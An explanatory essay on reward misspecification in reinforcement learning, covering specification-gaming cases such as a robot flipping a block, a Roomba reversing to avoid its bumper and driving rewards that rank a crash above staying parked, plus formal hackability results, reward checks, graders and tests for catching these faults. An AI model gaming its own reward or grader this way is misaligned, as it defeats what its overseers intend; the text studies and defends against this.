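When a reward depends on a measurement crossing a threshold, there may be an easier way to cross it than the one the designer had in mind. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to raise that face by flipping the block upside down.

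They suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Each added condition closes a loophole but makes success rarer. If an untrained arm met each of three conditions one time in a hundred, independently, it would meet all three about once in a million attempts.

Thresholds can also go wrong when someone reuses a reward. *PhySA* (2026), a study of smoother walking in humanoid robots, carried over a survival bonus that required the robot's body to be at least 1.1 metres high. This worked for the original simulated humanoid, but the body height of the Unitree G1, used in the follow-up test, is only 0.793 metres. The G1 could never earn the bonus, so it lost 10 points on every step, however well it stood.

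The repair sets the threshold at 76.9 per cent of each robot's standing height, or 0.61 metres for the G1. The robot then earned the bonus on 94.1 per cent of steps. But the bonus is the same at any height above the threshold, so a G1 that squats at 0.62 metres earns as much as one that stands straight. Even with the repair, the gain in smoothness seen on the original humanoid did not appear.

If an agent can trigger a rewarded event repeatedly, it may earn more from the event than from completing the task. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a soccer robot from 1999 that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it to touch it as often as possible. If a touch earns 1 point and a goal earns 50, a robot that touches the ball every second step earns 100 points in a 200-step run, more than it would for scoring a goal. The designer can reward only the first touch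 and record in the state that the robot has received this reward. But then a robot that loses the ball earns nothing for getting it back.

In some tasks, an agent that only has to succeed for a moment can learn to reach its target without learning to stay there. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated humanoid trained only to reach its target lunged at it at full speed and collapsed on arrival. With the largest network, it reached the target in every test but spent almost no time there. When the training objective also required it to remain at the target, it slowed down as it approached and kept its balance. For the same reason, Rudin and colleagues rewarded their four-legged robot's position over a full second. With too short a period, the robot would jump or lean towards the target at the last moment.

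Rudin and colleagues found that rewarding only the final position also made the return harder for the algorithm to predict, and that changing the random seed could make a training run fail. They doubled the number of steps collected from each robot between updates to make training more stable.

### Sensors that miss what matters

A robot's reward often has to come from its sensors, and an agent can improve a sensor's reading without improving what the sensor measures. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose owner connected it to a neural network, rewarding speed and penalising presses of the bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumper at the back.

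Suppose a robot with a bumper only on its front earns 1 point per step for speed and loses 10 points each time the bumper is pressed. If it hits the furniture once every twenty steps in either direction, it earns 10 points per twenty steps driving forwards and 20 driving backwards, because rear collisions don't press the bumper.

The Roomba story comes from a tweet, but a similar case appears in published research. An agent in a simulated world was supposed to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. It learned to press an object against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after contact ended.

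A second kind of sensor makes such tricks harder. The Roomba's designer could also penalise sudden stops, whichever way the robot is facing. This would catch rear collisions, but it would also penalise sensible emergency stops.

A designer can sometimes remove an unintended incentive just by changing the formula. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises a robot for mechanical work, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. This product is negative when a motor resists a movement, so a plain penalty would turn work of −10 into a reward of +10. Errors in the simulated contacts could let the robot collect such rewards. The paper therefore penalises the absolute value of the work, so −10 and +10 receive the same penalty. This change also penalises useful braking.

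### Damage with no price

A reward function gives zero weight to anything it leaves out. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for reaching the door and loses 1 per step. If walking around a vase takes 22 steps and walking through it takes 21, the robot earns 78 points by avoiding the vase and 79 by breaking it. Maximizing reward therefore means breaking the vase to save one step.

*Specification Gaming Examples* documents a simulated robot arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. This put the block in the right position, and the reward apparently did not account for whether the table moved.

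The simplest repair is to add a term to the reward. A penalty of 5 for breaking the vase lowers the return of the destructive route to 74. Rudin and colleagues penalised the acceleration of their robot's feet, because hard impacts with the ground were noisy and could damage the motors. Each term protects only what the designer has thought of, and needs its own weight. A general penalty for disturbing anything would cover the vase, the table and many other things, but it would also discourage the robot from opening doors.

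### When a stand-in reward cannot be hacked

In all these cases, the written reward ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build a definition on this. Let J_true be a policy's expected return under the reward the designer really wants, and J_proxy its expected return under the stand-in, or proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

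J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such policies exist, a higher proxy return can never mean a lower true return. Ties under either reward are harmless.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms. The numbers are the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen:

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
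| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The ignored kitchen is worth no more than either other room |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms |

So a proxy can leave things out and still be safe, provided they never outweigh what it includes. But this holds only if the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. Suppose it can, and the proxy is the safe one that leaves out the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning the whole house one day in five, at random, and nothing on other days has an average true return of 0.6 and an average proxy return of 0.4. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers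 the true one.

The same trick works in general. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions produces every level of return in between. If some other policy falls at different levels on this scale under the two rewards, a mixture between those levels will have a higher return than that policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. To avoid this, each policy must fall at the same level under both rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

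A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, and with all policies allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or correctly adding potential-based shaping produces an unhackable proxy, but simplifying the reward by hand almost never does.

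The result holds even if the policies are limited to those that come close to the highest return, or to those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Both sets contain small variations in every direction, which is enough for the proof.

It helps to consider only a finite list of policies, such as those that never choose at random. For any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same return. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, which doesn't contradict the true reward's ranking. But this proves only that some safe proxy exists. Two of the four proxies in the table still fail, even though the robot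 has only eight combinations of rooms to choose from.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. One wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever find those policies. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a given agent will exploit its reward, but it does show that a reward isn't necessarily safe just because it is a simpler version of the right one.

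*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward cannot be hacked relative to two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. This means the repaired reward cannot rank that best policy above the reference policy when the reference policy is actually better. The proof does not cover other policies that an agent passes through during training.

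### Stand-ins that are right most of the time

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaces the all-or-nothing test with a more practical one. It measures how well the proxy correlates with the true reward over the situations that a reference policy, such as an existing controller, encounters. It defines reward hacking as training on a correlated proxy and getting a policy with a lower true return than the reference. If the existing controller's true return is 60, a new policy that gets 50 counts as reward hacking, but one that gets 70 does not, even if 100 was possible.

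The boat race fits this definition. Score and progress probably correlate when people race, but people seldom circle in a lagoon, so the correlation is weak evidence of how they relate when a boat does.

The proposed remedy is to penalise the agent for visiting different situations from the reference policy, or visiting the same ones with very different frequency. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it, the weight on this penalty is

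λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and σ measures how much the proxy reward varies. With a perfect correlation the weight is zero, so the agent can go wherever the proxy leads. At r = 0.9, which sounds high, the weight is still 44 per cent of what it would be with no correlation at all. With the penalty included, the training objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true return, which is more than a designer gets from an ordinary handwritten reward.

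The guarantee requires a reference policy and a value for r. To estimate r, someone has to score a sample of situations by the true reward, which is hard if nobody has written that reward down. The penalty also discourages better ways of doing the task if they look unlike the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on the same definition and uses robust optimisation, which selects a policy for its performance in the worst case that the known correlation allows.

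## What can be checked before an agent is trained?

A designer can work out the return of any trajectory without training an agent, whether the trajectory is logged, simulated or imagined. Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for reward functions, several of which use such calculations, and tried them on published rewards for self-driving cars. On each of the first three checks, most of the rewards they could test failed.

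### Eight checks on 19 driving papers

The 19 papers include every one that Knox and colleagues found on the subject at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from venues that specialise in driving. The team tried to reconstruct the whole problem for ten of the papers, mostly by contacting the researchers who wrote them.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Failing it is | Result for driving |
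|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a method, with no argument that they are safe | A fault | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| 2. Preference mismatch | A trajectory that scores higher than one everybody prefers | A fault | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would not accept | A fault | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old's |
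| 4. Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in trained agents that raises the return | A fault | No blatant cases |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term | A fault | All 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms that count the same outcome | A warning | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until agents behaved well | A warning | All 8 teams that described their process |
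| 8. Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, step length or ending conditions | A warning | 9 of 10 papers |

The split between faults and warnings follows the paper's 2023 journal version. An earlier preprint listed four of each and counted missing outcomes as a warning. The change makes sense because a reward function gives no weight to outcomes it leaves out. But someone still has to decide which outcomes to include. Knox and colleagues used their own list for driving and call the exercise highly subjective.

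Counting the papers that used shaping also took judgement. Thirteen clearly rewarded methods, such as steering straight or keeping to the middle of the lane, and two more arguably did. Using shaping is not a failure in itself, because it can be safe. However, Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of those eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or argued that the shaping was harmless.

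A designer can't fully carry out the loophole check before training, because it starts from observed behaviour. Someone notices a bad habit in a trained agent and compares the return of the agent's trajectory with the return of a copy edited to remove the habit. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Before training, the designer has to guess what the habits will be. Knox and colleagues suspect that they saw no blatant loopholes because trial and error had already removed them. They did find a mild one. One team's reward encouraged its cars to stay in the centre of the track, and the team reported that the cars took worse paths because they always tried to stay there.

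Trial and error gets only a warning because some of it is legitimate. Designers may tune a separate shaping reward by watching agents, or correct the reward when an agent's behaviour changes their minds about what the task is. The eight driving teams described adjusting weights and terms until the agent drove well enough, which is looser than either of these.

Incomplete descriptions matter because a penalty of 0.1 per step means little to a reader who doesn't know how long a step is. The first author of one paper could not tell Knox and colleagues how long a step lasted in simulated time.

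### A crash worth 501 points

In lecture slides, Knox rates the search for preference mismatches as the most powerful of these methods. For driving, the search needed only two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked.

One of the rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the other lane, 2 for moving fully onto the pavement, and 0.00002 times the damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, with total damage in the crash, Knox and colleagues get these returns:

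| Drive | Progress | Speed | Damage | Leaving the lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wrecking the car reduces the reward by only as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The damage weight would have to be about 25 million times larger before staying parked gave a higher reward. Perhaps somebody chose the weight for damage measured in much larger units.

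Seven of the nine testable rewards ranked the two drives this way. The tenth paper's reward couldn't be tested because collisions appear to be impossible in its task. One of the seven was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Excluding it leaves six of eight.

All nine rewards rank a successful trip highest, so an agent that always drives perfectly never has to choose between crashing and staying parked. The mismatch matters when success is uncertain. People sometimes decline to drive in severe weather, but an agent trained on one of these seven rewards would have no reason to stay parked.

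### Break-even crash rates

The other two rewards ranked staying parked above a certain crash, but a car rarely faces a certain crash. It faces a chance of one. The third check therefore compares staying parked with a gamble that ends in success with probability p and in a crash otherwise. The indifference point is the p at which the two have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

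Suppose a car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p = 100/110, or about 0.91. This is one crash in eleven trips. A car that crashes once in twelve trips therefore does better by driving than by staying parked, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for success and may seem severe.

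To compare rewards with real drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance per crash. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash counts as half a trip. In the example, that makes 10.5 trips per crash, or 10.5 km if a trip is one kilometre long.

One of the two remaining rewards, for crossing a road junction, gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. An idle car collects step penalties until time runs out, so its return is −1, against −10.1 for a crash and 0.8 for success. Driving and idling therefore break even at p = 0.835, or one crash in about six crossings. As a crossing is 20 metres long, that is one crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards, for driving among pedestrians, breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km, which is 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and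 colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Their estimate is rough, since it multiplies police-reported collisions by a general figure for the effect of alcohol, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the conclusion.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. For the strictest reward, the preprint's appendix prints −515.71 as the return of the crash, which would make p about 0.82. The formula in the same appendix gives about −2,342, which does yield the stated p of 0.96. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. At the junction paper's discount factor of 0.99, the break-even rate changes from about one crash in six crossings to one in eight. This change is small, but it could be large for longer trips, so a designer should run the check with and without discounting.

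The equation can also be solved for the crash penalty. If people would tolerate one crash in 100,000 trips, and a successful trip earns 10 and idling earns 0, the penalty has to be about a million. Critics could reply that an agent will never learn to drive with such a penalty, because early in training it scores best by staying parked, just as the half-trained walking robot scored best by standing still.

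Knox and colleagues answer that a penalty lenient enough for a beginner is too lenient for a competent driver, and that the definition of the task shouldn't change with the agent's skill. They suggest setting the true penalty by the risk people accept, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the agent improves. Starting with a good policy might also get the agent past the point where parking is best. This is sound in principle, but they did not train an agent that way and list an empirical demonstration as future work.

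### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

A single mismatched pair proves that a reward has a fault, but it doesn't say how well the reward matches a person's preferences overall. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), from Muslimani and colleagues, turns many such comparisons into one score. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, the designer calculates which trajectory in each pair has the higher return, and the score is

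TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ counts those that tie only in the person's ranking. Five trajectories make ten pairs. If the rankings agree on eight and disagree on two, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical rankings score 1, and completely reversed rankings score −1.

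The items in a pair can also be gambles. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with returns of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a drive that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise, with an expected return of 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

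That is a fairly high score for a reward that favours a one-in-ten chance of a crash. TAC counts every pair equally, so a mistake about safety lowers the score no more than a mistake about which of two smooth rides is smoother. The score also depends on how hard the pairs are. If the designer adds ten easy pairs to the first example, each comparing a perfect trip with a disastrous one, and the reward ranks them all correctly, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although the reward is the same. And if no trajectory in the set contains a collision, a reward whose collision weight has the wrong sign could still score 1. A designer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

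Muslimani and colleagues got varied trajectories from agents that they had partly trained on different rewards. A designer could also use demonstrations by people, or the half-trained and deliberately bad runs needed for measuring the influence of each reward term. Both trajectories in a pair should start from the same state, because potential-based shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state. If the potential is minus the distance to the door, this subtraction gives a robot that starts 40 metres away 30 more points than one that starts 10 metres away, whatever either of them does. When both start from the same state, the subtraction is equal and doesn't affect the comparison.

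It is also better to compare whole trajectories than short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites evidence that people's choices between clips are explained better by regret than by the rewards collected in them. Regret is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. For example, a clip of a robot walking briskly away from the door may contain little penalty and still look terrible.

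The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a harder test. It measured whether a reward's TAC predicted which trained agents a vision-language model would later prefer in a racing game. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons. Fully ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairs, so the two results are closer than they look. Even so, a score of 1 on five ranked trajectories is very little evidence about a reward with a dozen terms.

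### Distances between reward functions

If the designer already has a reward known to be right, a program can compare the new reward with it directly, without asking a person. The program can't just subtract one from the other, because two rewards can have very different values and still rank every policy the same way.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

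C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital S, S′ and A stand for states and actions drawn at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it lowers the average by the same amount, and the subtraction removes it. The added average does the same for s′, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps and turns it into a distance:

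D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and a positive scale factor have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues wanted a way to evaluate a reward without relying on the agent it produces. Suppose a person likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Measuring the distance between this reward and one that matches the person's preferences can expose the wrong order before A becomes unreachable.

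They also proved that a small distance limits how much return a designer can lose by training on the wrong reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of a reward, γ is the discount factor, and K is 1 or more, depending on how well the chosen steps cover what the best policies do. This limit is loose, because even with K at 1, a distance of 1/16 allows a loss as large as a typical reward on every step forever.

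Later work has mostly tried to fix how EPIC chooses its steps. EPIC draws states independently, so it averages over steps that can't happen, such as a delivery robot jumping 40 metres at once. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward learned from data may give meaningless values for such steps, and replaces EPIC's average with one over more realistic steps. A handwritten reward is still defined for impossible steps, but its values there don't affect what the agent will do.

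Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and used the environment's actual rules. Their distances give both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so the loss must be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. They argue that in practice the loss should be measured over all pairs of policies, not only the best ones, and that EPIC then provides neither limit. The drawback of their method is that the designer has to estimate the value of states, which Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, say can be nearly as demanding as training in a large environment. Their own distance is for cases where only a few steps have been recorded. In a ten-by-ten grid, for example, a formula that allows jumps between any two cells must consider at least 10,000 steps, while an agent that moves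 one cell at a time can make fewer than 400.

All of these distances measure how far one reward is from another, so a designer needs the true reward to check a candidate against, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several candidates and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at it. This is risky for handwritten rewards, because people make the same mistakes. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment scored states in the same way, and many of their rewards were wrong for the same reason.

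The distances are more useful for checking a change. After rewriting the reward code or adding a potential-based hint, a designer can compare the new version with the old one and expect a distance of almost zero. The designer can also use a sparse success reward as the reference for a dense version. A large distance here is only a reason to look closer, because two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently.

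### Trajectory tests

Programmers routinely write unit tests, which are small checks that run whenever the code changes. A designer can test a reward function in the same way, by writing out a few trajectories and asserting how they should rank. Here are four for the delivery robot, whose reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress, −0.1 per unit of energy, −5 for a collision and 10 for arriving:

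```python
def total(steps, gamma=1.0):
    return sum(gamma**t * reward(*s) for t, s in enumerate(steps))

# each step: distance before, distance after, energy, collided, arrived
good   = [(40 - i, 39 - i, 7.5, 0, i == 39) for i in range(40)]
crash  = [(40 - i, 39 - i, 6.0, i == 19, 0) for i in range(20)]
idle   = [(40, 40, 0, 0, 0)] * 200
pacing = [(40, 39, 6.0, 0, 0), (39, 40, 6.0, 0, 0)] * 100

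def test_ranking():
    assert total(good) > total(idle)      # 20 against 0
    assert total(idle) > total(pacing)    # 0 against -120
    assert total(idle) > total(crash)     # 0 against 3: fails
```

The robot's reward has the same fault as the seven driving rewards. Crashing halfway earns 20 points for progress and loses 12 for energy and 5 for the collision, so it scores 3 points more than standing still. The reward would pass the test with any collision weight above 8.

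A weight of 9 is still far too low. A crash now returns −1 and a good trip returns 20, so the robot would break even if it crashed on 20 of every 21 trips. The weight has to be about 20,000 for the robot to break even at one crash in 1,000 trips. The designer therefore needs to test the break-even crash rate as well as the ranking, and has to decide on an acceptable rate before writing the test.

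Looping trajectories should run until the time limit. In the earlier example, the bicycle earned 60 points per lap and 1,000 for riding straight to the goal, so circling earned more only from the seventeenth lap. A ten-lap test would not have revealed that the hint was faulty.

It also helps to write the expected rankings before choosing the weights, because a designer who runs the function first may be tempted to copy its answers into the test. Pairs of trajectories that differ in one respect are the easiest to interpret, such as the same trip with and without a broken vase, or with and without a pedestrian having to step aside. If someone later finds a trained agent exploiting a loophole, the designer can add that trajectory to the tests so that the same fault can't return unnoticed when the weights next change.

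### Range and unit checks

The designer can find other mistakes before comparing trajectories by listing the smallest and largest value each weighted term can take in one step and over a whole run. In the CARLA reward, progress would range up to 1,000 and damage down to −0.00002, a difference that should prompt the designer to check the units. For the G1 robot, which was too short to earn its survival bonus, the list would have shown a maximum bonus of zero.

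A related test varies one measurement and checks whether the reward changes in the right direction. More damage should never raise the reward, and if a term penalizes spinning, neither should a faster spin. The spin penalty that GPT-4 wrote for a robot hand would fail this test because it shrank toward zero at high speed.

The effect of the simulator's step rate needs a separate check. If a simulator goes from 10 to 20 steps per second, a penalty of 0.1 per step rises from 1 to 2 per second, while a bonus for arriving stays the same. Running the trajectory tests at both rates will show whether a ranking changes.

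Finally, the tests should use the rewards the learning algorithm receives. Some training code clips every reward to a range such as −1 to 1 to keep learning stable. Knox warns about this with an example in which clipping turns rewards of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving into −1 and 1. For the delivery robot, a collision weight of 20,000 would pass the tests on the original function. After clipping, the 19 steps before the crash give 0.4 each and the crash gives −1, so the trajectory returns 6.6 and again scores higher than standing still.

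*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) planted bugs of this kind in working systems. In a treasure-hunting grid, clipping removed the difference between large and small treasures. Another version cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so that it made sense for the agent to stay near the small ones. A range check would find the first bug but not the second, because every number still looks ordinary. Finding the second takes a ranking test that compares a trajectory that crosses to the large treasure with one that stays near the small ones.

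### Solving a small version exactly

Handwritten trajectories cover only behaviour that the designer thought of. For a small enough model of the task, a program can find the best policy without any help. Value iteration, the method Booth and colleagues used to check their participants' rewards, starts with a guess of each state's value and repeats

V(s) ← maxₐ E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

until the values stop changing. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum.

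Given the grid-world reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the program would produce a policy that steps back and forth forever if future rewards are discounted only slightly. The designer could therefore discover this flaw without having imagined it beforehand. Booth and colleagues' results depended on the layout, so the designer should solve several versions, including extreme ones with long distances or frequent bad luck.

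The method works only when the number of states is small. Ten measurements with ten possible values each make ten billion states, so the designer has to simplify a problem like a walking robot. A model with one obstacle, one route round it and a few levels of battery charge can still show whether the weights favour hitting the obstacle. It can't show the effect of anything left out, such as the robot's ability to lean on the obstacle for balance.

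The formal verification methods in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) certify policies after training. They use mathematical proof to show that a policy meets a requirement, for example that a trained controller never enters a forbidden region. Someone has to state the requirement, and the methods don't check the reward function used to train the controller.

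### Automated tests of reward code

The closest work on testing the reward code itself concerns graders, the programs that score a language model's output. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested graders by fuzzing, a standard technique in software security that feeds a program many awkward inputs. The inputs were answers to arithmetic problems, structured commands to software tools, and short programs, each labelled as correct or incorrect. Ray ran every input through both a grader with planted bugs and a stricter grader, and collected the cases that only the buggy one accepted.

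| Task | Wrong answers accepted by the buggy grader | By the strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool commands | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 55.7% | 0% |

The high percentages don't measure how common such bugs are, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the awkward inputs with the same kinds of bug in mind. The disagreements were useful because they pointed to specific repairs. The buggy arithmetic grader accepted any answer that contained the right number. Requiring a marked final answer cut its error rate from 83 to 23 per cent, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors. Ray also stresses that a grader that makes no errors on the generated cases may still make them on others.

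Math-verify, one of the existing open-source graders Ray tested, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. Ray's rules required the right number to be given as the final answer, but all ten only mentioned it in passing. Another grader accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer answer formats. A grader can always avoid rewarding wrong answers by rejecting more, so a test set needs examples of good behaviour as well as bad.

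*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained language-model agents to carry out tasks such as banking and travel booking under written rules, and used a program to check that they obeyed. The paper recommends running the model's attempts through the checker before training to find legitimate actions that the checker refuses. This replay found several such refusals under the paper's own rules. In 26 of the 71 training attempts that completed the task but apparently broke a rule, the checker had mistakenly refused a legitimate action.

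The same procedure would suit a handwritten robot reward. A designer can generate thousands of variations on a few recorded trajectories by adding a collision, cutting the run short or repeating a section, and check that the return moves in the expected direction each time. Some systems that write rewards automatically already use a simple version. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes one that checks how often successful trajectories outscore failed ones before doing more training.

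### What passes every test

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* describes the basic limit of a checkable reward, which is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent." The tests have the same limit, because a person who forgot an outcome when writing the reward, as Alice forgot lava, will probably forget it when writing the tests. Asking a second person to write the trajectories should help, particularly someone who will have to live with the robot, although that person may disagree with the designer about how to rank them.

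A test can also miss a loophole that depends on something its writer doesn't know about the environment. In the boat-racing game, comparing the total reward for finishing the course with that for circling in the lagoon would have exposed the problem. But nobody would have written the circling trajectory without first noticing that three targets stood close together and kept reappearing.

A reward function can also pass every test and still be useless for training. One that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise scores every success above every failure, so it passes the ranking tests, but an agent that starts by acting at random may never succeed and so never receive the 1.

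## What can be checked only by training agents?

Training tries far more behaviour than a designer can write tests for and pushes the agent towards whatever earns the most reward, so it can expose loopholes that nobody thought of. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the first systematic study of what agents do with faulty rewards, reports an example from the video game River Raid. Agents were rewarded for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that made both easy by holding their plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on.

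### Why some faults appear only under optimisation

Designers usually choose a reward with ordinary behaviour in mind. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of self-driving cars that share a road with human drivers and should keep everyone's journeys short. Average speed looks like a good reward, because when people drive, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained with this reward stopped on the slip road and never joined the motorway. Motorway traffic no longer had to slow down for them, so the average speed rose, while everyone on the slip road was stuck. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a designer could check the reward against any amount of recorded driving and find nothing wrong.

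A fault can also stay hidden early in training. Suppose a robot divides an hour between delivering parcels, tidying shelves and standing still. People value a minute of delivery at 2 and a minute of tidying at 1, but the designer set the reward at 2 for delivery and 3 for tidying.

| Stage of training | Minutes delivering | Minutes tidying | Written reward | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
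| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 24 | 36 | 156 | 84 |
| Finished | 0 | 60 | 180 | 60 |

While the robot has idle time, it can earn more reward by doing more of both jobs, which is also what people want. Once the hour is full, it can earn more only by moving time from deliveries to tidying. Each minute moved adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1 from the value to people.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general explanation of this kind. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies have limits, like the hour in the example. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the written reward fastest. When the policy reaches a limit, it has to turn and follow that limit, and the new direction may lower the true return.

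Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true return. They generated pairs of random rewards in small simulated worlds, treated one as the true reward, blended the two to make proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, though the figure could be quite different for rewards that people write. They also derived a rule for stopping training before the fall, which is guaranteed to work if the designer knows how far the proxy can be from the true reward. The rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to allow for the worst case.

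### Nine faulty rewards and larger networks

Pan and colleagues used four simulations, in which an agent controls some of the cars on a busy road, tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, plays the video game River Raid, or gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each simulation they chose a true reward and wrote one or more faulty versions of it. Some had a wrong weight, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

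Researchers trained agents on faulty rewards and scored the agents with the true ones. To vary ability, they changed the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Fault in the written reward | Did the true return fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lane too small | Yes | Yes |
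| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
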